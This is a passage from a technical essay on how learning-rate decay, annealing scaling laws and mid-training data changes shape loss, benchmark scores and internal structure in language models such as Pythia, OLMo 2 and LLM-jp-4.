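For a model with 594 million parameters outside its embeddings, a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 million tokens per step, Tissue and colleagues obtained

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂.

Suppose two copies of this model train on the same text. One follows a cosine schedule like Pythia's, which ends at 10% of the peak learning rate after 300 billion tokens. The other follows a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion tokens, like OLMo 2 7B's. The table gives the formula's rounded values for both schedules and for a cooldown branch that leaves the long schedule at 270 billion tokens and decays linearly to zero.

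| Schedule | Tokens | S₁ | S₂ | A·S₁^(−α) | C·S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300B cosine | 136B | 5.88 | 0.073 | 0.162 | 0.030 | 2.760 |
| 300B cosine, completed | 300B | 8.25 | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.074 | 2.688 |
| 5T cosine | 136B | 6.81 | 0.0003 | 0.149 | 0.0001 | 2.777 |
| 5T cosine | 300B | 14.96 | 0.0016 | 0.097 | 0.0006 | 2.724 |
| 5T cosine to 270B, then cooldown | 300B | 14.22 | 0.174 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 2.656 |

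At 300 billion tokens, the unfinished run has 1.8 times the S₁ of the completed run but only about 1% of its S₂. The first ratio would be 2.0 if the completed run's cosine ended at zero. The extra S₁ lowers the unfinished run's loss by 0.0375, but the missing annealing raises it by 0.0733, so its loss is 0.036 higher overall. If the unfinished run instead has a cooldown over its last 30 billion tokens, it ends with a lower loss than the completed run, because it keeps most of its additional S₁ and gains nearly as much S₂.

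The formula can also be used to estimate what lowers the loss late in Pythia's training. From 136 billion tokens, where Biderman and colleagues place their phase change, to the end of the run, annealing accounts for 61% of the predicted fall in loss on the short schedule, compared with about 1% over the same tokens on the long schedule. Much of the widening of Pythia's term-frequency gap therefore happened while the falling learning rate was reducing the loss more than the additional text was. This makes it harder to dismiss annealing as a cause of the widening, but doesn't show that it was one.

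These numbers depend on the constants. Tissue and colleagues also fitted a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a peak learning rate three times as high. With those constants, the unfinished run's disadvantage is 0.084 instead of 0.036, and annealing accounts for 69% of the later fall instead of 61%.

With the first set of constants, the predicted losses for the two schedules differ by less than 0.002 over the first 50 billion tokens. This supports treating Pythia's first stages as independent of its schedule length, at least in terms of loss.

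The formula also shows that the point at which two runs align depends on the quantity being matched. On the long schedule, S₁ reaches the completed run's value at about 165 billion tokens. The predicted loss matches the completed run's only at about 650 billion tokens with the first set of constants, or about 1 trillion with the second. None of these long-schedule checkpoints has had annealing comparable to the completed run's.

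### How well the law is tested

The best evidence for the law comes from schedules that were not used to fit it. Tissue and colleagues fitted the constants to runs of 20,000 steps with constant and cosine rates, then predicted the loss in runs of 60,000 steps with other schedules, including one that repeatedly raised the rate again. The mean error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 at these losses, much smaller than the 0.036 difference in the example. Predictions were about as good for a 293-million-parameter model over 120,000 steps and for a small mixture-of-experts model.

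In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the 1-sqrt curve lowers the learning rate by multiplying its peak by 1 − √x, where x is the completed fraction of the decay. The rate therefore falls steeply at first. Earlier work had reported that this curve gave a lower loss than a cosine-shaped decay whatever the length of the decay. The formula instead predicted that 1-sqrt would give a lower loss than cosine when the decay took up 10% of training, but a higher loss at 50%. New runs of 50,000 steps confirmed both predictions.

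In the longest test, which is also the closest to modern training, Tissue and colleagues fitted their formula to 30,000-step runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the loss of a 350,000-step run (1.4 trillion tokens), including the drop during its final decay. They also applied the formula to published loss curves from BLOOM-176B and from OLMo-1B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. These results are weaker evidence because they fitted the curves instead of predicting them, and a formula with four free constants can fit many smooth curves.

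The constants apply only to one combination of data, model size, batch size and peak rate. The formula can estimate how a longer schedule would have affected a given model, but it can't directly compare Pythia-6.9B with OLMo 2 7B, whose peak rate is 2.5 times as high. The loss drop from annealing also grows with model size, so the 594-million-parameter constants may understate it for a 7B model. The formula predicts only the loss, not particular abilities.

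The formula's one known flaw is that it keeps lowering the predicted loss for about a thousand steps after the learning rate reaches zero, even though the weights can no longer change. Tissue and colleagues tried a correction and found that it barely changed the fits.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, offer a rival formula without this problem. They start from the observation that runs with the same summed learning rate reach similar losses. When training steps are very small, training approximates a continuous descent, and the summed rate plays the part of elapsed time. A gap remains between a run with a constant rate and one whose rate has fallen, and the multi-power law describes this gap as the combined effect of every reduction in the rate:

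L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B·Σ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)·G(ηₖ^(−γ)·Sₖ), where G(x) = 1 − (1 + Cx)^(−β).

S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warmup, S₁ is the sum since warmup, and Sₖ is the sum since reduction k. G starts at zero and approaches one, so each reduction takes effect gradually. In the annealing law, a reduction has had 63% of its effect after 1,000 steps, regardless of later learning rates. In the multi-power law, the effect grows with the sum of the learning rates since the reduction, and stops growing if the rate reaches zero.

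Luo and colleagues fitted their constants on at most three runs and accurately predicted the loss curves of other schedules. They also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The schedule they found kept the learning rate constant for a long stretch, then lowered it, much like a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In a 400-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, this schedule beat a cosine schedule and two tuned warmup-stable-decay schedules.

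The multi-power law has more constants to fit, and its derivation assumes that the learning rate never rises after warmup. It therefore doesn't cover a run like Olmo 3 7B's, where the rate rises sevenfold at the start of mid-training. The annealing law does cover such a run, and it predicts that the loss would rise temporarily at that point even if the data didn't change.

Both formulas use the learning rate that the developer sets, but the size of an update relative to the weights can differ across a network. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the multi-power law to an effective learning rate for one group of weights, the matrices that map the wide middle of each feed-forward layer back to the model's normal width. If parts of a network follow different effective schedules, a training stage in one part may not match the configured schedule well.

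### The river-valley picture

The scaling laws describe how the loss falls during decay but only partly explain why. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the loss, plotted over all possible weights, resembles a river valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downstream. Each training step estimates the slope from a small batch of text, so it includes some random error. This error pushes the weights up the sides, and the slope pulls them back, while they slowly move downstream.

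The loss is then the height of the river at that point plus the height of the weights above it. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream faster but also makes them bounce higher up the sides of the valley, which hides the progress. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle towards the river, and the loss drops quickly.

A simple case shows why the loss should drop roughly in proportion to the fall in the learning rate, as in the annealing law. Suppose the loss across the valley is ½hx², where x is the distance from the river and h is the steepness of the sides, and each gradient contains random noise with variance σ². Under plain gradient descent with rate η, the average height above the river settles at about ησ²/4, so halving the rate halves this height. Settling takes on the order of 1/(ηh) steps, which could also explain why the loss lags behind the rate. This is only a guide,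 because Adam is more complicated than plain gradient descent.

Wen, Li and colleagues prove a version of this account for landscapes in which the river changes direction slowly and the curvature along it is much smaller than the curvature across it. It has not been proved that real language models have such landscapes, but there is some evidence that they do. The loss falls and then rises along a straight line between the weights of two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, as one would expect if the checkpoints lie on opposite sides of a valley. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, the loss falls all the way from the earlier to the later one.

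Wen, Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the learning rate goes back up after a decay. The usual way to continue a warmup-stable-decay run is to return to the last checkpoint before the decay and discard the annealed model. They instead continued from the annealed model at the full constant rate. With models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and annealed checkpoints at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, this gave a lower validation loss than the usual method for the same compute. So some of the progress made during a short decay survives a return to the high rate, and the decay does no obvious harm.

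Raising the learning rate after a full cosine decay has worked less well, with earlier studies finding performance losses that were hard to recover. Wen, Li and colleagues suggest that a long period at falling rates damages the model's ability to continue learning, while a short decay does not. The annealing law cannot represent such damage because it depends only on S₁ and S₂. If the damage is real, it could explain some of Olmo 3 7B's behaviour early in mid-training, because that model completed a cosine decay to 10% of its peak rate before the rate rose again.

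### Cosine against a constant rate with a cooldown

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compares a cosine learning-rate schedule with a constant rate followed by a short decay, using the same model and data. The two schedules produced nearly identical losses in a 210-million-parameter model, as long as each used its own best peak rate. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak. The decay took up the last 20% of the steps and used the same mix of text as the rest of training, so the change of rate alone must explain the drop in loss during the decay.

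In the worked example, both runs have the same peak rate, so the long schedule with a cooldown has a larger summed learning rate and is predicted to beat the completed cosine by about 0.03. Halving the constant rate removes that advantage, so this result does not conflict with the example.

A cooldown can be short. In a run of 200,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, 10,000 steps of 1-sqrt decay nearly matched a cosine schedule. For a 124-million-parameter model, the cooldown overtook the cosine schedule when it lasted between 10% and 20% of training, and making it much longer brought little benefit.

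Hägele and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text and averaged their scores on common benchmarks.

| Schedule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cosine to 10% of peak | 46.26 |
| Cosine to zero | 45.88 |
| Constant, then linear cooldown | 46.20 |
| Constant, then 1-sqrt cooldown | 46.23 |

The schedules also performed equally well over 460 billion tokens. Their losses matched in an 8-billion-parameter comparison too, but it lasted only 12 billion tokens. Annealing a cosine all the way to zero improved the loss but lowered the average benchmark score by 0.38 points. That difference is too small to mean much without repeated runs, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss isn't always the best on every test.

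Some benchmark scores rose when the cooldown began, but others did not. A researcher who plotted only the scores that rose might have reported a new stage near the end of training.

Much longer runs give similar results. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, compared schedules before training a family of Japanese–English models. At 100,000 steps, a warmup-stable-decay run with a 20,000-step decay had a lower final loss than a cosine run. At 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens, runs with long decays beat the cosine run on loss and on combined Japanese and English benchmark scores. Decay length mattered much more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or at the cosine schedule's minimum, and the longest decays they tried worked best.

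They report these comparisons without giving the size of the differences. The advantage over the cosine could also depend on whether both schedules used their best peak rates, which determined whether the result was a win or a tie in the smaller experiments. Together, the two studies support the claim that a warmup-stable-decay schedule is at least as good as a cosine. A developmental comparison therefore doesn't have to treat models trained with a constant rate and a cooldown as inferior substitutes for cosine-trained models.

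The production run for the 8-billion-parameter model provides more useful evidence about stages. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in the main run and started branches in which it fell to zero over 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens. The branches ended at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and the researchers do not mention changing the data for any branch. In each branch, benchmark scores rose rapidly soon after the decay began.

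The rise occurred during the learning-rate decay, whenever the decay took place. If it had depended on reaching a certain amount of text, it would have appeared at the same token count in every run, including the main run. Any late stage could be tested the same way, by starting the decay earlier and checking whether the stage also moves earlier.

### Whether decay creates or reveals a change

A jump in scores during decay could mean that the model has learned something new, or that the high learning rate had been masking something it had already learned. In the second case, the stage began before the jump, and scores from intermediate checkpoints understate what the model had learned by then.

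Several results favour masking. Hägele and colleagues moved in a straight line between the weights of checkpoints from before and after a cooldown and found that the loss fell smoothly along the way, so the cooldown had not taken the model over a barrier into a different region of the landscape. They also averaged the weights of a constant-rate run over windows of up to 2,500 steps. Averaging cancels much of the bouncing but can't teach the model anything, because it involves no further training. The averaged models had considerably lower losses than the individual checkpoints, though still higher than models that had gone through a real cooldown.

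The remaining gap could mean that the model also learns something during decay, or only that averaging removes the noise imperfectly. The experiments that continued training from annealed models suggest at least some learning, since those models kept an advantage after the learning rate went back up.

A large jump on a benchmark may not require a new ability. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 100 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves 37% of such problems. If slightly less noisy weights raise its accuracy on each token to 99.5%, it solves 61%. In the second phase of LLM-jp-4's training, the learning-rate decay after about 10 trillion tokens brought particularly large gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks that the model solves step by step. Both require long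 chains of correct tokens, so a small improvement on each token could explain the gains.

The learning rate may also affect which kinds of prediction a model learns. Wen, Li and colleagues trained a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one only. Some tokens have one likely successor, such as "Rico" after "Puerto", while others, such as "the", have thousands. The toy model mainly learned the predictable cases at a constant high rate, then improved on the uncertain ones during decay. They suggest that facts in real text are among the predictable cases and so form the river, while the freedom of word choice in ordinary language forms the valley's sides.

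If this carries over to large models, factual knowledge should accumulate steadily while the learning rate is high, and decay should mostly improve how the model divides probability among many reasonable continuations. The LMEnt models fit this prediction poorly, since they learned the highest share of new facts in the last stretch of training, when the learning rate was lowest. However, the toy model can't represent anything that depends on more than one preceding token, as most questions about facts do, so the conflict isn't decisive.

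A smooth fall in the loss is also weak evidence about individual circuits. Two checkpoints on the same smooth path could use different attention heads for the same task, just as other heads took over from some of the original ones in Pythia-160M without a loss of accuracy. Hägele and colleagues cite an earlier result from the developers of MiniCPM, a small model trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. During the decay, the slope of the loss along the direction of training shrank and the curvature grew, which the developers took as a sign that the model was approaching a local minimum. That fits with weights settling into a valley, but it doesn't show which abilities or structures depend on the settling.

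### Learning rate and the timing of internal changes

A more direct way to study internal structure is to change the learning rate and see whether the structure forms at a different time. *Learning to Read Out* does this for the output layer, or readout, by changing that layer's learning rate from the start of training. The experiment doesn't involve decay, but it shows that the timing of an internal change can depend on the learning rate.

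Researchers usually date an ability from the model's answers, and every answer passes through the readout, so it is useful to isolate the readout's effect. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 prefers "is". Replacing its readout with the one from the end of training, while leaving the internal vector unchanged, changes the preference to "are". In Pythia-6.9B, by step 512, or about 1.1 billion tokens, a simple classifier could tell from the internal vectors whether the subject was singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A date based on answers can therefore be later than when the model began to represent the distinction.

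However, part of the improvement from swapping readouts may be misleading. On the agreement task, using the final readout at step 1,000 raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but rotating that readout to match the early one's orientation as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 56.6%. The classifier results are the stronger evidence for the delay because they don't depend on this swap.

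The study tested the effect of the learning rate by training 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order and from the same starting weights. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of, equal to or four times the normal rate. A fourth run kept the normal rate but halved the warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps. Each readout feature is a direction that the readout layer uses for some group of tokens, and its strength rises or falls over training.

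| Run | Median step at which features peak |
|---|---|
| Readout rate × 0.25 | 128 |
| Normal readout rate | 64 |
| Readout rate × 4 | 32 |
| Normal readout rate, half the warmup | 64 |

A faster readout also let the models' answers reflect the information in their internal vectors sooner. At first, a classifier could read more from the vectors than the answers showed. This gap closed by step 1,024 in all runs except the slowest, where it closed by step 2,048. At 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 lower than the normal run's and 2.08 lower than the slowest run's. By the end, all the losses were within 0.06 of each other.

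A large difference early in training had almost disappeared by 10 billion tokens. A researcher comparing two recipes at 0.27 billion tokens could conclude that one is far better when it only has a faster output layer.

These results are compatible with the idea that the summed learning rate, the S₁ of the scaling laws, sets the timing of these early changes. All the peaks come during warmup, when the rate grows in proportion to the step number, so the summed rate grows with the square of the step number. Quadrupling the rate then halves the number of steps needed to reach a given sum, which matches the move from step 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the warmup would bring a peak at step 64 forward only to about step 45, a shift that could easily go unnoticed with checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. The results don't establish the idea, because there was only one run per setting and the checkpoints are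 far apart.

Results from Pythia's different sizes are evidence against using the summed learning rate to time training stages in all models. The 70M model's peak rate is about eight times the 12B model's, so by the same reasoning it should reach an early stage in about a third as many steps. Yet verbatim retrieval began at about 1 billion tokens in models of every size, and Aoyama and colleagues could predict the onset of induction heads without a learning-rate term. Larger networks may need smaller changes in each weight to produce the same change in behaviour, which would reconcile these results. The readout may also be unusual, since it makes up about 42% of the parameters in the 31M models and about 10% in Pythia-1B.

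The corresponding experiment on decay would train several branches from one checkpoint on the same text in the same order, lowering the learning rate at a different point in each. OLMo 2 7B's retrieval heads would be a good subject because their number fell from more than 300 to fewer than 100 during a stage in which both the learning rate and the data changed. If they also disappear when only the rate changes, decay is enough to remove them. Raising the rate again would then show whether the heads depend on the current rate, in which case they should return, or whether decay has reorganised the network more permanently.

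## Mid-training and the change of data

Pythia has no phase like mid-training, because each of its models trained on one collection of text throughout. A change that appears only in stage 2 of OLMo 2's training, such as the loss of most of the 7B's late-forming retrieval heads, could come from the learning-rate decay, the new data or both. Early stages, such as when Olmo 3 develops a preference for correct word forms, don't have this problem because they end long before mid-training begins.

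### OLMo 2's stage 2

For stage 2, in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero, Walsh and colleagues drew three samples from Dolmino Mix 1124, of about 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. They trained the 7B on the smallest and the 13B on the other two. The 13B uses larger batches, so it trains on 100 billion tokens in about 12,000 steps, the same number the 7B needs for 50 billion.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of 50B sample | Share of 100B sample | Share of 300B sample |
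|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 752B | 47.2% | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| Mathematics, mostly synthetic | 10.7B | 20.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers | 17.0B | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7B | 7.1% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Academic papers | 58.6B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 1.3B | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

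Much of this text isn't new to the model. The web pages come from the same collection as those in stage 1, but were passed through two automatic quality filters, and the academic papers and encyclopedia articles were also in the stage 1 mix. The only new sources are the mathematics, the instructions and the Stack Exchange pairs, which make up about 40% of the 50-billion-token sample and 24% of the largest one.

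The larger samples repeat the scarcer sources. The mathematics appears once in the smallest sample, twice in the next and four times in the largest. (The listed shares of mathematics for the two larger samples are a little too low for that many repeats, which would give about 20% and 14%.)

Walsh and colleagues averaged the weights of several stage 2 runs to get more out of the selected data. In a test of six candidate mixes, the average of three runs beat the best single run by 0.3 to 2.0 points on a set of multiple-choice tasks. For one mix, however, averaging lowered accuracy on a sample of GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 60.5% to 43.0%, an exception to their claim that averaging never hurt.

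### Scores before and after

The next table compares the last stage 1 checkpoint with the finished, averaged model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 24.1 | 67.5 | 37.3 | 75.1 |
| DROP | Reading, often with counting or arithmetic | 40.7 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 70.7 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 29.0 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 46.7 |
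| ARC-Challenge | School science | 72.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 83.5 |
| AGIEval | Standardised exams | 44.6 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 59.8 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 27.4 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 35.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 81.3 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 75.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 81.5 |
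| Average | | 50.6 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 66.8 |

GSM8K and DROP account for about two thirds of the average gain at both sizes. On the other seven benchmarks, the mean gain is between 4 and 5 points.

The jump on GSM8K mostly reflects when Ai2 added mathematics data, so it is not evidence of a stage that arises unprompted. Early versions of OLMo 2 did badly on this benchmark, and the team collected data to improve the score. Dolmino includes GSM8K's own training questions, almost 8,000 copies of such questions with the numbers changed, and a rewritten version of each. It also has about 6.5 billion tokens derived from 11 million synthetic questions in the same style, or about an eighth of the 50-billion-token sample. Collecting data to improve a weak benchmark score is ordinary practice, and the team looked at only 200 of the 1,319 test questions while choosing data.

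### Micro-annealing

To choose the mathematics data, the team ran short tests called microanneals. In each test, they trained the 7B model from the end of stage 1 on one source or a small group of sources, usually mixed with a similar amount of general web text, while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. The 19 tests used a total of 130 billion tokens, fewer than three full stage 2 runs would use.

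The table gives some of the results. The GSM8K scores are for the 200 development questions.

| Mathematics data | Tokens, including web text | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (end of stage 1) | – | 28.5 | 59.8 |
| Small mix, 35% of tokens | 0.58B | 63.5 | 60.1 |
| Small mix, about 12% of tokens | 1.72B | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| Small mix, repeated four times | 1.57B | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Synthetic questions, answers in code | 3.17B | 25.0 | 60.4 |
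| Synthetic questions, answers rewritten in prose | 6.40B | 65.5 | 61.4 |

The small mix has only about 200 million tokens of mathematics, including GSM8K's training questions. At the 7B's usual batch size, a run of 0.58 billion tokens lasts about 140 steps, and the score more than doubles in that time. The public OLMo 2 7B checkpoints are too far apart to show whether such a change is gradual.

The last two rows suggest that the form of the data matters a great deal. Both use TinyGSM, a collection whose answers are short programs. Training on the programs did not help, while training on solutions rewritten as prose explanations raised the score by 37 points. The prose run was twice as long, but the small mix gained almost as much from far fewer tokens, so length probably doesn't explain the difference. The model may already have had much of the arithmetic it needed but lacked practice at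 writing out a solution in words.

### Separating the data from the learning rate

Every microanneal lowers the learning rate as well as changing the data. To separate the two, researchers would train four branches from the same checkpoint for the same number of tokens:

| | Stage 1 data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | A: training as before | C: new data alone |
| Decaying learning rate | B: annealing alone | D: ordinary mid-training |

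If the letters stand for the branches' scores, B − A is the effect of decay on the old data, and C − A is the effect of the new data at a fixed learning rate. The interaction, D − B − C + A, is zero if the two effects add up. It would be positive if the model needed a falling rate to benefit from the new data, and negative if the falling rate limited what the model could learn from that data.

Walsh and colleagues tested B and several versions of D. Each run started from the 7B checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens and decayed the learning rate over another 50 billion.

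| Data during decay | Multiple choice | Written answers | MMLU | GSM8K (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Stage 1 mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, code and reference texts | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web, reference texts, instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web, reference texts, mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
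| Filtered web, reference texts, instructions, mathematics | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The share of the gain that comes from annealing alone differs by benchmark. Annealing on the old data produces 4.4 of the 6.1 points that the last mix gains on multiple choice, and 2.0 of its 3.3 points on MMLU. The text of the report gives the MMLU gain as 20 points, which must be a misprint. On tasks with written answers, annealing alone produces only 1.3 of 7.0 points, and on GSM8K the score drops slightly. GSM8K was tested with 200 questions, so a score near 27% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The small drop could therefore be chance, but the last mix's rise to 52.0% is far too large to be.

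A rise in multiple-choice scores during stage 2 is mostly what one would expect from any annealed model. In the LLM-jp-4 branches, for example, scores rose no matter when the decay began. The rise in mathematics scores depends on the data. Instructions alone also raised the GSM8K score to 46.0%, although that mix had no separate mathematics source and the team had removed instruction documents that overlapped with the benchmarks. Practice at answering questions may therefore be enough to produce much of the gain.

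These runs don't include C, so they can't show whether the new data would have worked without the decay. Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama (2025), of the Japanese LLM-jp project, tested new data with and without the decay. They took two models of 1.3 and 7.7 billion parameters, pretrained on 19.5 trillion tokens in four languages, and trained them on Ai2's 50-, 100- and 300-billion-token samples. In one set of runs the learning rate fell linearly to zero, and in the other it stayed at its value from the end of pretraining.

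The 7.7B model scored 14.86% on GSM8K beforehand. Its scores afterwards were:

| | 50B sample | 300B sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 51.25% | 17.74% |
| Decaying rate | 46.85% | 34.04% |

The new data therefore produced a large improvement without any learning-rate decay. At 50 billion tokens, the fixed learning rate did better on 10 of 12 benchmarks, and it had the better average rank with every sample size. The 1.3B model did best with a fixed rate and 300 billion tokens, which raised its GSM8K score from 1.17% to 27.90%.

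Decay may still be useful. Eguchi and colleagues do not give the value of the fixed rate. If pretraining had already lowered it to a small fraction of its peak, both sets of runs began with largely annealed models, and the remaining decay could add little. Their experiment also has no runs on the old data, so it can't measure the effect of decay alone on these models. Combining their C with the OLMo 2 team's B wouldn't solve this, because the models, tokenizers and earlier training all differ.

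The collapse with the 300-billion-token sample is harder to explain. That sample has about four times as many tokens of mathematics, yet at a fixed rate the 7.7B model ended only 3 points above where it started. Its scores on the other benchmarks differed by less than 2% between samples. The mathematics was a smaller share of the large sample, and the model saw it four times, but neither fact obviously explains a loss of more than 30 points. Variation between seeds is also an unlikely cause, because repeating the best 7.7B setup with other seeds gave a best single score of 53.53%, close to the original 51.25%. Whatever the cause, GSM8K is a poor measure of how much a model has developed during mid-training.

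Eguchi and colleagues also explain that the 17,600 documents listed for GSM8K's training split in Ai2's data table include the test split, which could look like contamination. The split used for training has 14,900 documents.

Walsh and colleagues also tested the effect of the learning rate used before stage 2. They trained two versions of the 7B model for 2 trillion tokens, with peak rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, then annealed each on 100 billion tokens of selected data. The two versions averaged 73.8 and 73.9 on nine multiple-choice tasks, but the one with the higher peak rate scored 2.8 points more on GSM8K. A higher rate might leave a model better able to learn from new data, though the team regards this as an idea to investigate further rather than a finding.

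### When the new data arrive

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, added mid-training, which the original Pythia models lacked, to models with Pythia's architecture. They trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on general web text for 128 billion tokens. Partway through, they mixed in code, mathematics, instructions, general knowledge or better web pages. A control model continued on the original text with the same cosine learning-rate schedule, so at each step the control and the mid-trained model differed only in their data.

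They then fine-tuned each model by training it briefly on examples of one task, and measured its loss on that task. For the 1B model, mixing in 20% code lowered the later loss on Python programs from 2.174 to 1.888. Mixing in 12% mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Mixes that didn't match the task mostly changed the loss by 0.002 or less, though code helped a little with mathematics. The mathematics mix also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model's loss on general web text was 0.116 lower than the control's.

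To measure the match between data and task, Liu and colleagues compared how often each token appears in different collections. The advantage of a mix M for a task T is

advantage = similarity(M, T) − similarity(original web text, T).

This token count predicted the improvement well at 70M, with a correlation of 0.87, and somewhat less well in larger models. The count ignores what the text means, so some of the benefit probably comes from familiarity with the symbols and layout of code or worked solutions. That agrees with the TinyGSM result, where the same problems helped when written in prose but not when written as code.

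The timing of the data change also affects the results. In the 70M and 160M models, the best result on code came from introducing a mix with 80% code early. When the code was introduced at 105 billion tokens, a mix with 80% code did much worse than one with 10%. Liu and colleagues propose that models are more adaptable early in training and that using a larger share of the new data can't make up for introducing it late.

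However, a later start on a cosine schedule also means a lower learning rate. The rate is 98% of its peak at 12.6 billion tokens, the earliest start, and between 8% and 17% at 105 billion, depending on whether the schedule ends at zero or at a tenth of the peak. The model also has less time to recover from the change. Low adaptability could therefore be a property of models further into training or simply the result of small updates. Repeating the comparison at a constant learning rate would help separate these explanations. It should include larger models, since Pythia itself gets worse late in training at 70M and 160M.

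The same study also compared the models' internal representations using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar and ignores rotations of their internal vectors. During fine-tuning on code, the last layer changed less in models that had already trained on the code mix. After fine-tuning, the models had similar representations whether or not they had been mid-trained. This suggests that the code mix moved the model early towards representations it would have reached anyway, rather than creating a different kind of structure. The comparison covers only code, and models with high overall similarity could still differ in individual attention heads.

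### Checkpoints on both sides of the boundary

Benchmark scores don't always reflect changes in what a model is ready to learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this readiness by briefly training 25 stage 1 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, and 12 from one of its stage 2 runs, with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

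For each arithmetic word problem, the model wrote four answers, and each received a reward of 0 or 1. The update then raised the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowered that of the others. One version rewarded correct answers, while the other assigned each reward by coin flip. With coin-flip rewards, any improvement had to come from what was already in the model and the prompt. Each run lasted 500 updates and ended with a test on 200 new problems.

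The table gives the range of final scores over four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones.

| Checkpoint | Score before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, 34B | 0.5% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Stage 1, 462B | 3.5% | 3.5–8.5% | 0–4.5% |
| Stage 1, 839B | 3.5% | 16.5–55% | 1.5–4% |
| Stage 1, 3,896B | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% | 2–13% |
| Stage 2, after 5B | 13.5% | 98.5–100% | 2.5–77.5% |
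| Stage 2, after 13B | 19.0% | 98.5–100% | 0–20% |
| Stage 2, after 21B | 26.0% | 98–100% | 3–89.5% |
| Stage 2, after 50B | 20.5% | 99–100% | 0–23.5% |

Mao and colleagues describe three regimes. Early checkpoints hardly respond to correct or random rewards, later ones respond to correct rewards, and some in stage 2 respond even to random ones. Ordinary testing would miss the change between the checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens, since both score 3.5% before reinforcement learning. This change occurs at a higher token count than Pythia's training reached, while OLMo 2's learning rate is still above 90% of its peak. Progress isn't steady. At 1,259 billion tokens one run with correct rewards reached 72.5%, but at 1,469 billion none exceeded 19.5%.

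To check that later checkpoints weren't just producing better answers to learn from, they trained the last stage 1 checkpoint and the first stage 2 checkpoint on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the stage 1 model, the stage 1 model gained 0.6 points on average and the stage 2 model gained 4.5. With answers written by the stage 2 model, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 respectively. The weights must therefore have changed in a way that made this training more effective.

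The new data are the most likely cause. After 5 billion tokens of stage 2, the learning rate has fallen by only a tenth, from about 20% to 18% of its peak, but the model has trained on about a billion tokens of mathematics, much of it in the style of the test. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to the task, the data mix and the learning rate all change together in stage 2.

The response to random rewards is less stable than the term "regime" implies. Across the 12 stage 2 checkpoints, the average change over eight runs ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. None of the runs from the last checkpoint gained more than 3 points, but eight runs could easily miss a rare success. Another test at that checkpoint used 32 seeds and replaced the questions with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem.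 The best run in that test reached 68.5%.

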